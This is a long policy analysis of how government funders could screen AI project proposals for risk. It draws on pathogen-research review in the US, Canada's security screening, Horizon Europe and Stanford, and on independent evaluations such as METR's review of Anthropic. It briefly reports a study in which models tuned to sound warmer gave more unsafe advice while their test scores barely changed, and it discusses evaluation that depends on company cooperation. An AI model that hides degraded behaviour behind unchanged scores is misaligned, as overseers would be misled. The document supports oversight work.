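An official with no technical training can learn most of what matters about the risk of a hospital scheduling tool before it is built. The tool produces a timetable that clerks can change, and the hospital can go back to its old method the next morning. The plausible harms are long waits, delayed care and leaked patient records, and nobody could use the tool to attack a power grid.

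A specialist would ask which patients would have to wait. Suppose patients who live near the hospital miss 10 percent of appointments, and patients who depend on a rare bus miss 30 percent. The tool predicts this correctly and double-books only the second group. Both patients then turn up in 49 percent of the doubled slots (0.7 × 0.7), and one of them has to wait. The hospital wastes less time, but all the extra waiting falls on people who already struggle to get there. The specialist could find this out before the company writes the software by trying the double-booking rule on last year's appointment records. The specialist might also ask how well the tool will work at a second hospital, since AI systems often get worse in new settings.

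Nobody can know yet how the clerks will behave. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, and clerks in a hurry may stop checking the timetable. It is also too early to know whether the hospital will later use the same predictions to decide who gets an appointment at all. That would make the same software a different and more dangerous product.

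### A model that designs proteins

A biotechnology startup wants $2 million of computing time to train a model that designs proteins for new medicines. It plans to publish the model's weights so that any laboratory can use them.

Even without understanding proteins, the official can see that the project combines biology with open release, and can send it to a specialist for that reason alone. Some funders of biological research already set aside certain experiments for review in much the same way. The official should not assume that the field routinely takes precautions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open to anyone. In another study, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

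The specialist can ask whether the training data include viruses that infect people, and whether comparable tools are already public, in which case one more adds less danger. The startup's good intentions would be weak evidence that its tool is safe. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to make molecules less toxic, and it made them more toxic instead. But AI designs often fail in the laboratory, and some experts think that equipment, materials and practical skill are still serious obstacles to building a weapon.

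Leaving dangerous data out of the training set would help, but perhaps not for long. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective in open protein models, but that further training by someone else could undo its effect. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), argues that AI agents skilled at programming can recover some of what developers filter out. It recommends that developers of powerful biological models verify who their users are. A company can't verify users after publishing its model's weights, so a specialist who agreed with GovAI would have to challenge the startup's release plan. The startup can still change that plan easily before the agreement is signed.

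No one can know at this stage what the model will add to other tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns that testers who examine AI agents and biological tools separately may miss abilities that the two have in combination. The research organization RAND says that agents may reduce the expertise people need to use biological tools, and that few tests measure this. Some doubt would remain even once the model was finished, because laws and treaties on weapons restrict what researchers may try, so researchers often have to test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

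### Computing time for a general-purpose model

A third company asks for help with $3 million of computing to build an English and French assistant that drafts letters, answers questions and writes code.

An official can start by estimating how much computation the money would pay for. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $3.50 an hour, $3 million pays for about 1.2 × 10^24 calculations. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 by 2025, more than 80 times as many. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models trained with 10^24 calculations reach about 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions. Leading models already do better than people with doctorates on those science questions. If the company trains its model from scratch, the result will almost certainly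 be weaker than models that anyone can already use, and will add little danger to the world.

The company could instead spend the $3 million adapting an open model that somebody else trained at far greater expense. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models did as well on hacking tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The assistant could therefore be far more capable for the same budget, and the official could not tell this from the budget line. The most useful question to ask this company is which model, if any, it will start from.

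Once the company has named a model, a specialist can test it or look for results that an AI security institute has published. The specialist can also check what the company's changes might do. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models adapted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests barely changed. A startup that wants a friendly assistant could make the same change and truthfully report that its test scores had barely changed.

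Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose assistant will be able to do, which tools its customers will connect it to, or what they will ask of it. Progress outside the project makes any forecast less reliable. Estimates of the yearly improvement in training methods range from twofold to sixfold, so by the end of a three-year project the same computing might achieve what would take 8 to 216 times as much today. An official who approved the project because $3 million buys only a weak model could be wrong by the time it ends if the company is free to start again with newer methods.

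### Can officials sort the safe projects from the rest?

Some people think these difficulties matter for only a small share of public funding. Most applicants want to build something like the scheduling tool. An official can spot the others without a forecast, from features such as work on biology or hacking, an agent that acts without approval, a general-purpose model, or decisions about people's health and rights. In the US grant notices described earlier, only 25 of the 407 that involved AI were in areas where it could affect people's rights.

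Suppose a government funds 1,000 AI projects, of which 20 could do serious harm. Program officers fill in a checklist of each project's features, and it flags 150 projects, including 18 of the 20. Specialists then have to read 150 files instead of 1,000. Of the 850 projects they don't read, two are dangerous, or one in 425, compared with one in 50 overall.

Others reply that the hard part comes after the sorting, when the specialists must find the 18 among the 150 files. For general-purpose models, they would be guessing at abilities that even the developer can't foresee. A project can also change after it passes. The hospital may extend its tool, or a company may publish a model it promised to keep private. A buyer may then adapt the published model for a purpose that no official considered. Applicants will also learn the checklist, and some will describe their projects in ways that avoid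 being flagged.

Both sides seem right about different decisions. There is a good case that officials can decide which projects need a closer look, but also that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe by reading its proposal. The three proposals support the first point, since an official could have sorted them in an afternoon. The two sides still disagree about how much harm comes from ordinary projects that change later. There is little evidence on this because funders rarely check what happened to a system after the last payment.

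A funder is less constrained by Collingridge's dilemma than a regulator who gets involved once the product is on sale, because the funder can hold back later payments. If a company has to report any new base model, use or release plan before claiming its next payment, officials get a second chance to judge the project. This works only while the funder still has money to withhold and the company still controls the system. If the protein startup publishes its model's weights in the second year, stopping the third year's payments won't undo the release, so officials need to decide whether to allow open release before they sign the funding agreement.

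## What happened where funders had to review risk before paying?

A few funders must judge a project's danger to other people before they release money. US health agencies do this for experiments that could make a virus deadlier, and Canada's research councils do it for partnerships that could pass sensitive knowledge to hostile governments. The European Union reviews the ethics of the research it funds, including work on AI. Stanford University has reviewed the harm its own AI research might do to society.

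Most of the applicants are university researchers, so these cases don't fully apply to industrial AI funding. But the funders have had to decide which projects need closer review and who has the authority to reject them, and an AI program would have to decide the same things.

The reviews changed some projects and stopped others. It is much less clear that they caught every project that needed review, because they usually relied on the applicant, or on an official at the agency that wanted to fund the work, to identify those projects.

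### Four pathogen projects in seven years

In 2012 two research teams published experiments that altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. In the fall of 2014 the US government stopped paying for gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 projects that included such experiments, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

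In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing such experiments individually. It covered proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are germs that people have made more contagious or harmful, and that could spread uncontrollably and make many people seriously ill. The framework did not cover germs found in nature, outbreak monitoring, or work on producing vaccines.

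The funding agency had to recognize which proposals fell under the framework and refer them to a departmental review group. All the referrals came from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), where a program officer checked proposals and a committee then decided which to refer. The review group applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could respond to an accident, and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. The group could only advise, and the funding agency made the decision.

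The group reviewed four projects. ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the group, lists the outcomes on its *Research Reviews* page. NIH had funded two of the projects, both on bird flu, in 2013, and had moved their money to other work during the pause. In 2018 NIAID referred them to the group, which accepted them with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019. The researchers had waited more than four years, mostly because of the pause.

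In the other two cases, referred in 2019 and 2024, the group found the dangerous parts unacceptable as proposed. NIAID cut those parts from the 2019 project and funded the rest. It funded none of the 2024 project. So no project went through the review unchanged.

The review group saw only four cases, though, a small share of the research closest to its subject. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year that involved any of 15 especially dangerous germs and toxins. Most of those projects probably did not try to make the germ more dangerous, so the figure doesn't prove that NIAID missed any cases.

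### Why the auditors were not satisfied

GAO's main complaint in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people would take it to mean more likely than not and others certain. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said that the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance, in which it told staff to err on the side of including proposals when in doubt.

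The four cases also leave out proposals that researchers changed before department review. When NIAID's committee decided that a proposal needed that review, it could offer the researchers other options, such as removing the risky experiment or submitting a new proposal. Removing the experiment at that point would be a success for the framework, and perhaps its most common one, but HHS has published no count of such cases.

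HHS also kept its reviewers' names and qualifications secret, so GAO could not tell whether the group had the right expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over gain-of-function research, that publishing details could expose researchers' intellectual property, and that reviewers are more candid in private. These are good reasons to withhold names but weaker reasons to withhold reviewers' fields of expertise, which were closer to what GAO had asked for. By December 2025, HHS had not acted on the 2023 recommendations.

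The secrecy makes the small official record hard to check. According to GAO's 2023 audit, the review group found the 2019 project acceptable if the researchers took additional measures against the risks. According to ASPR's page, the group found the project's dangerous parts unacceptable as proposed. These could be two descriptions of the same advice, but outsiders can't tell because HHS does not publish proposals that it refused to fund.

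Experts also disagree about what the public got from such research. When GAO asked eight of them in its later audit, four said that gain-of-function work had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Reviewers had to weigh benefits against risks before the experiments began, but experts still disagreed about the benefits years later. Seven of the eight could not name an accident or outbreak that had definitely come from this research, while the eighth blamed it for the COVID-19 pandemic.

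### From a narrow trigger to a ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a much broader policy. According to COGR, an association of US research universities, it greatly increased the number of germs, toxins and types of experiment that needed review, and placed substantial new burdens on universities. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy. The order also led NIH to suspend funding for the riskiest work that June.

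NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics quoted in the article objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. If the counts are right, officials suspended ten times as many projects in one year as they had reviewed in seven years under the old framework.

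The replacement policy came more than 14 months after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If research could produce one of these outcomes, a new independent body must review it and confirm that it won't fall under the ban. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift from a list of regulated germs toward the possible consequences of the research.

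The researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls under either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the university or company write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the work, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The independent body should advise the agency within 90 days of receiving these documents, or within 30 for urgent cases. Researchers who find that their funded work may have crossed into the banned category must stop and report it within 24 hours. The government can revoke an institution's funding and exclude it from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

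The policy deals with some of GAO's complaints. It counts an outcome as potential if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but very unlikely. The independent body also has to provide its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

Critics still find the wording vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that it would complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.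 The government answers that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

Much of the new system is not operating yet. Universities and companies have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects that NIH had already paused will stay paused until the agency issues its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. ASPR's page lists no reviews under the new policy.

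The policy has a large gap for AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The startup in the earlier example, which wants to train a protein-design model and publish its weights, would not need the independent review. A laboratory that used federal money to make a dangerous agent designed by the model would need the review, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the administration chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology rather than bar funding for it.

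### Canada's security screen

Canada's research councils screen for a different danger, that a foreign government will obtain research it could use against Canada or its allies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships* (2023) lists sensitive research areas and warning signs about partners. According to the University of Toronto's *National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships (NSGRP)*, researchers must submit a form with their application that identifies risks from the subject and the partner and explains how they will reduce those risks.

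The council then decides which applications to refer to national security officials. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) explains that the department and its partners in the intelligence community advise the council on the referred applications. These advisers can use information that neither the researcher nor the council has.

The Canadian government tested risk reviews on grants for university research with private companies. Its guidelines applied to 1,158 applications between July 2021 and July 2022, and the funding council referred 48 of them, about 4 percent, according to the Government of Canada. The council refused to fund 32 of the 48 because officials concluded that nobody could reduce their risks enough.

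Security officials refused two-thirds of the applications referred to them, so the review had consequences. The high refusal rate may also mean that the council referred only the most obvious cases. If officials would have refused 1 percent of the other 1,110 applications, the council's screening missed about 11, compared with the 32 it caught. The council could estimate how many it misses by sending security officials a random sample of the applications it would normally not refer.

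In 2024 Canada added a policy on sensitive technologies, including AI. Researchers whose project would advance a listed technology must attest that nobody working on it is affiliated with, or receives funding or in-kind support from, any foreign institution on a published list. The policy is separate from the earlier guidelines but complements them, according to the University of Windsor. The Government of Canada has named AI, quantum computing and genetic engineering among the fields where illicit transfer of knowledge poses major challenges.

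Because the list is published, an attestation is much easier to check than a promise to use AI responsibly. But the list gives no information about institutions that are not on it. Security screening can also make researchers wary of harmless partnerships abroad. The Government of Canada replies that it wants to build trust so that researchers feel able to raise possible risks and ask for advice.

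The screen also takes preparation. The University of Windsor tells its researchers to allow time for a security review before they apply and does not guarantee a review at short notice.

Neither check protects the people who will use an AI system, because a company with no foreign ties could pass both with a dangerous product.

### Ethics conditions in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, funds companies as well as universities. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment, in which they state whether they will develop, deploy or use AI. Under the European Commission's guidance, those who will should consider, for example, whether the system could discriminate against people or influence human decisions, and how they will deal with the risk. Scientific evaluators separately judge whether the AI is technically sound.

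Independent ethics experts help the European Commission screen proposals that are in line for funding, and proposals with serious or complex problems get a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project with or without conditions. The Commission must reject a project that is ethically unacceptable, or end it if the problem emerges later. The schedule for review before funding is tight, because the Commission normally aims to sign grant agreements within eight months of the application deadline.

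The conditions are the most useful part for an AI funder. Applicants must meet some of them before the Commission signs the grant agreement. Others become deliverables in the agreement, meaning items the recipient must produce by a set date, such as a report from an independent ethics adviser. If the tumor-detection company's error rates were a deliverable, their absence would be as visible in the file as a missing financial report.

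The rules don't show how often experts impose conditions on AI projects or refuse them. They also don't show whether deliverables lead to changes in the AI system, since a consortium could write an excellent report on bias without changing its model.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

University ethics boards in the United States protect people who take part in a study but generally do not consider how the results might affect everyone else. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes how Stanford tried to fill that gap in a grant program for AI research.

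Every project the program chose to fund had to go through a review. Researchers wrote a short statement of the risks their work posed to society and to particular groups, and how they would address them. A panel of faculty from different fields read the statements and could send them back with questions. Researchers received no money until they had completed the review.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29 percent) and automatically discussed all six larger ones with their authors. All 41 eventually went ahead. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. A panel like this would very likely have asked the tumor-detection company which hospitals its scans came from.

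Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project, which could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. Judging by the margins of error, about 26 researchers answered, so the 58 percent is roughly 15 people, and the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The answers may also be a little generous, since the researchers' own colleagues ran the review.

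The evaluation came too early to show whether researchers kept their commitments. A follow-up could compare each statement with the finished project, and this would take little work because the commitments are already in writing.

### How the four compare

| System | Trigger | Who reviewed | Reviewed | Changed or sent back | Refused | Who decided on the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen framework, 2017–2024 | Funding agency expects an enhanced pandemic germ | Confidential group of HHS officials | 4 | 3 | 1 in full | Funding agency, after non-binding advice |
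| Canadian security pilot, 2021–22 | Research council sees a security risk in the form | National security departments | 48 of 1,158 | Not published | 32 | Research council, after security advice |
| Horizon Europe | Applicant's self-assessment and expert screening | Independent ethics experts | Depends on the call | Conditions in the grant agreement | Possible, including after signing | European Commission |
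| Stanford, first year | Every project chosen for funding | Faculty panel | 41 | 10 of 35 small grants sent back | 0 | University grant program |

Reviewers who mainly advise researchers tend to improve projects, while reviewers who look for a particular threat tend to reject them. The difference may come more from the projects than from the reviewers. For example, a researcher can fix an unrepresentative dataset but can do little about a partner company that answers to a foreign military.

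Stanford's trigger catches every project in its program, but it covers only 41 projects. If a government used it for a thousand AI projects a year, reviewers would either need far more time or read most files carelessly. The American and Canadian triggers save reviewers' time but miss any project that nobody flags. The US government has changed its trigger repeatedly, from three kinds of virus in 2014 to seven kinds of outcome in 2026, and scientists have complained about vagueness or burden. A clear list goes out of date, and replacing it with a definition based on consequences avoids that problem but leaves people unsure which projects count. An AI program would face the same problem if it had to choose between a limit on computing power and a phrase such as "could cause serious harm".

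Stanford's reviewers and the independent ethics experts in Horizon Europe mainly see projects that have already done well in the ordinary competition, and the American review covers only research that an agency is considering funding. Reviewing risk late saves a great deal of work. At the Strategic Innovation Fund, a late review would have covered only about one statement of interest in twenty. But it also means that officials have already decided they want a project by the time the risk reviewers object to it.

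### Can applicants report on themselves?

All four systems begin with what the applicant writes or what an official infers from it. This works better than one might expect when reviewers read every answer, as at Stanford, where the panel could spot a careless statement and send it back. It works worse when an applicant can avoid review by answering no.

To catch wrong answers, the new US policy lets the independent body audit up to 25 percent of the negative answers each year. If it audited the full 25 percent at random, a researcher who wrongly answered no would still have a 75 percent chance of avoiding an audit, and one who did so on five proposals would have about a 24 percent chance of avoiding an audit on all five. That is a fair deterrent for a laboratory that applies every year, but a weaker one for a startup that may apply only once.

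Heavy penalties can also make honest researchers avoid a subject. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher can lose funding for hiding a dangerous result or for failing to recognize one. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网. An AI funder that punished every unforeseen harm might mostly discourage applicants from looking for harms.

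### What would carry over to firms with trade secrets?

Funders have ways to review risk while protecting confidential information. The US policy applies to companies that receive federal life sciences money, and it directs officials to protect confidential business information. University committees can have their members sign nondisclosure agreements. Experts who review Horizon Europe proposals must keep them confidential. The Canadian government published the number of applications it referred and refused without revealing information about individual companies.

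The choice of reviewers is a bigger problem. Stanford's panelists were colleagues of the applicants and did not sell competing products. In a small industry, reviewers may well work for a rival or have ties to the applicant, as at Canada's clean technology foundation. Canada's security officials avoid this conflict because they work for the government, but the government would need to hire people who understand AI as well as its intelligence staff understand espionage.

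The committee that the US policy requires at each institution would not work well for AI startups. A startup with 20 employees, most of whom own shares, cannot find five experts with no stake in a colleague's project the way a large university can, so it would need someone outside the company to review its assessment.

The threat of losing future grants would also deter a firm less than a university laboratory that depends on them. A company that receives only one contribution loses little if the government then bars it for five years. A better tool in industrial funding is to withhold the next payment. Officials could combine this with a rule from the US policy that requires recipients to confirm that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which makes it easier to sue a recipient who lied to get the money.

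An AI company might also give up public funding and complete the same project with private investors, while NIH scientists who lost funding for a risky experiment had few other sources of money. GAO found that HHS had little oversight of privately funded pathogen research, and an AI funder would have none over a company it had turned down. If the company could go ahead anyway, the funder may protect the public better by paying for a safer version of the project than by refusing it. If the project depends on public money, a refusal can stop the harm altogether, but only if someone has the authority to refuse and ministers have not already announced the project.

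## What would a specialized technical review of AI proposals need?

Authority to refuse projects is of little use unless reviewers can tell which ones to refuse. To do that, they need the expertise to judge a company's training plans and tests, and access to its code, models and internal data. They also need independence from the minister and the applicants, and enough money and time. The UK, the US and Canada each have a public AI institute that meets some of these needs, but none of the three lists advising funding programs among its tasks.

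### People who can judge a test

Companies supply most of the evidence in their own applications, and weak evidence can look impressive to a program officer. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models that relied partly on a survey about their use. METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's staff thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. They also knew from their own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A program officer would probably not have noticed these problems.

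Suppose a company reports that its tumor detector finds 90 percent of tumors in scans from rural hospitals, after finding 18 of 20 in a test. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. If the detector had found 180 of 200, the range would be about 85 to 93 percent. The company might object that only one scan in 100 shows a tumor, so it would need 20,000 scans to get 200 tumors. A specialist would know that the company can use scans of confirmed tumors from hospital archives instead.

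Judging a training plan takes other knowledge. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, the system can score well by recognizing the patient, so a specialist would ask how the company separated the two sets. A specialist might also ask why the company wants $2 million of computing to train a model from scratch when it could adapt an existing one for much less. Few people know machine learning, computer security and radiology equally well. A review office would therefore need a small permanent staff who understand how developers build and test AI systems, and a list of specialists in particular fields to call on.

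### What outsiders learn from inside a company

METR's staff spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Six staff members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

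The internal data changed the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had mostly kept its old pace. Scores for unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain and helped raise one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could also rule out faster growth in computing as the cause because it saw how much computing Anthropic had used for training, which an outsider could only have guessed.

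METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

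But even with access, METR's estimate was uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and partway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. The public knows even less, because Anthropic could redact non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

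A government reviewer could get more access than METR did, because METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill and a funder can require access in the funding agreement. Officials would not have to publish what they saw, but the Auditor General's staff should be able to read it, or nobody could check the reviewers' work.

For an ordinary applicant, the most valuable internal record may be its list of failed tests. Suppose the tumor-detection company builds 20 versions of its system, each of which truly finds 85 percent of tumors, and tests each one on a fresh set of 100 tumors. The best version will typically score about 92 percent by luck alone. The company could truthfully report that score, but a reviewer who saw all 20 results would conclude that the system finds about 85 percent of tumors.

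Companies are more willing to give outside evaluators access than one might expect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave evaluators access to its most capable internal models. Startups may be more nervous, since one stolen idea could ruin them, but they also need the public money more. Access is also wasted on reviewers who lack the expertise to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

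### Authority, and independence from two sides

METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a project. A funder's reviewers could clear a proposal, clear it with conditions, or refuse it. It is harder to decide whether the minister may overrule them.

If reviewers only advise, a minister eager to announce a project can ignore them without anyone finding out, but a veto would let unelected specialists block a project that an elected government considers worth the risk. A reasonable compromise would let the minister overrule a refusal by giving written reasons to the Auditor General and, after officials remove trade secrets, to the public. Advice alone can influence decisions when a funder habitually follows it, as Canada's research council did when it refused 32 applications on security grounds. But those applications were for university partnerships, which ministers are rarely waiting to announce,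 so there is less political pressure to ignore the advice. There is a stronger case for a veto over steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

A testing body can lose its independence from politicians, as has happened in the US. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior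 officials to the White House. Critics fear the center could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. They may be right, but the public has little reason to trust a center that doesn't publish its findings.

Reviewers also need independence from companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work, which seems like good practice. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. In an earlier check of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

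A public review would do better to follow the usual auditing rule, under which the applicant may correct errors and mark trade secrets but reviewers control the text. A government could also ban reviewers for a year or two from taking a job with a company they had assessed. A longer ban might drive away good candidates, since most other jobs in the field are at such companies.

### What the three institutes have

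| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US center | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | About US$10 million a year | $50 million over five years from 2024, plus $50 million in the 2026 strategy |
| Main work | Tests leading models before and after release; researches safeguards | Tests models, supports US adoption and secure deployment, follows Chinese competition | Research on emerging risks, evaluations of models |
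| Place in government | Science and technology department | Commerce Department, informally reporting to the White House | Federal industry department, ISED |
| Role in funding | Awards its own grants for safety research | None listed | Helps pay for safety research |

AISI is by far the strongest of the three. It has more than 100 technical staff, early access to leading models, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks. In 2025 its adverts offered the most senior researchers about £145,000 a year. That is a very good salary in the British civil service, but leading AI companies pay several times as much. AISI recruits well anyway, which suggests some specialists will accept lower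 pay for interesting work and a chance to influence policy.

The US center had a budget of US$11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026), about an eighth of AISI's. Even if it spent all of that on staff at US$250,000 each, including overheads, it could employ only about 40 people. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked Congress for US$28 million for the center in 2027. The extra money was for testing commercial AI systems, including for threats from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons, and for analyzing Chinese models. The center's five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented in March, include adoption of AI and competition with China, but not grant review.

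Canada's institute started with about $10 million a year, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the new $50 million as funding for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models. If the government spreads that money over five years, the institute's yearly budget will roughly double, to about a sixth of AISI's. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that the same strategy has $130 million for commercializing AI research.

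AISI's staff already choose between research proposals when they award its grants, which are worth more than £15 million. Canada's institute is contributing to a $29 million research program that AISI runs, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Two of the three institutes therefore help to fund safety research, but no program that funds commercial AI projects seems to routinely ask any of the three whether a project is safe.

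The Canadian institute would be an obvious place to start because it belongs to the department that runs the Strategic Innovation Fund and the AI Compute Access Fund. Officials could send it a proposal without a new law. But being in that department puts the reviewers under the minister who announces the projects. The institutes also specialize in advanced models and have little reason to employ experts in hospital scans. They could review the general-purpose models and protein-design tools, and leave the tumor detector to medical experts.

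Reviewing proposals also carries a risk for the institutes. AISI can test models before release because companies cooperate, and a company might be less open with testers who could later advise against its subsidy. A funder can address this by making cooperation a condition of funding.

### From a short form to a final audit

A workable review would put the cheap steps first and save the specialists' time for a few proposals:

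| Step | Who does it | Effort | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Program officer, from a signed form | 15 minutes per proposal | Ordinary assessment, or specialist review as well |
| Specialist review | Two specialists | 40 hours each | Clear, clear with conditions, or refuse |
| Tests before payments | Tester with no stake in the company | About two weeks per test | Pay, or wait until the company fixes the problem |
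| Stopping | Reviewers, who inform the minister | Days | Suspend the project and recover money |
| Audit | Auditors, partly after the last payment | A sample of files | Corrections to the form and to the reviewers' methods |

The form would cover features that an officer can identify without a forecast, such as work on biology or hacking. The company would also state which existing model, if any, it will start from and whether it will publish the weights. The company signs the form, so a false answer would break the agreement.

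The specialists should talk to the company before deciding, because many problems will be easy to fix at this stage. A startup that learns its release plan is dangerous may change it. Two reviewers should write their opinions separately before comparing them, so that the minister can see from their disagreements which points are in doubt.

The right to stop needs careful drafting. Ending payments does not stop a company that already has a working model, so the ban on publishing the weights would have to continue after the agreement ends. The agreement should also name the events that trigger a suspension, such as a serious accident or an unreported change of base model, because officials are reluctant to question a project their own minister has praised. It also helps if officials can withhold a payment before anything goes wrong. Canadian officers must already certify that a company is entitled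 to a payment, and that certificate could also require the tester's approval.

Reviewers could write down forecasts, such as "the system will find at least 85 percent of tumors in rural hospitals". Auditors could then compare these with the results, as well as checking that officers had filled in the forms. After a few dozen projects, it would be fairly clear whether the reviewers were competent.

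### How many files would the specialists read?

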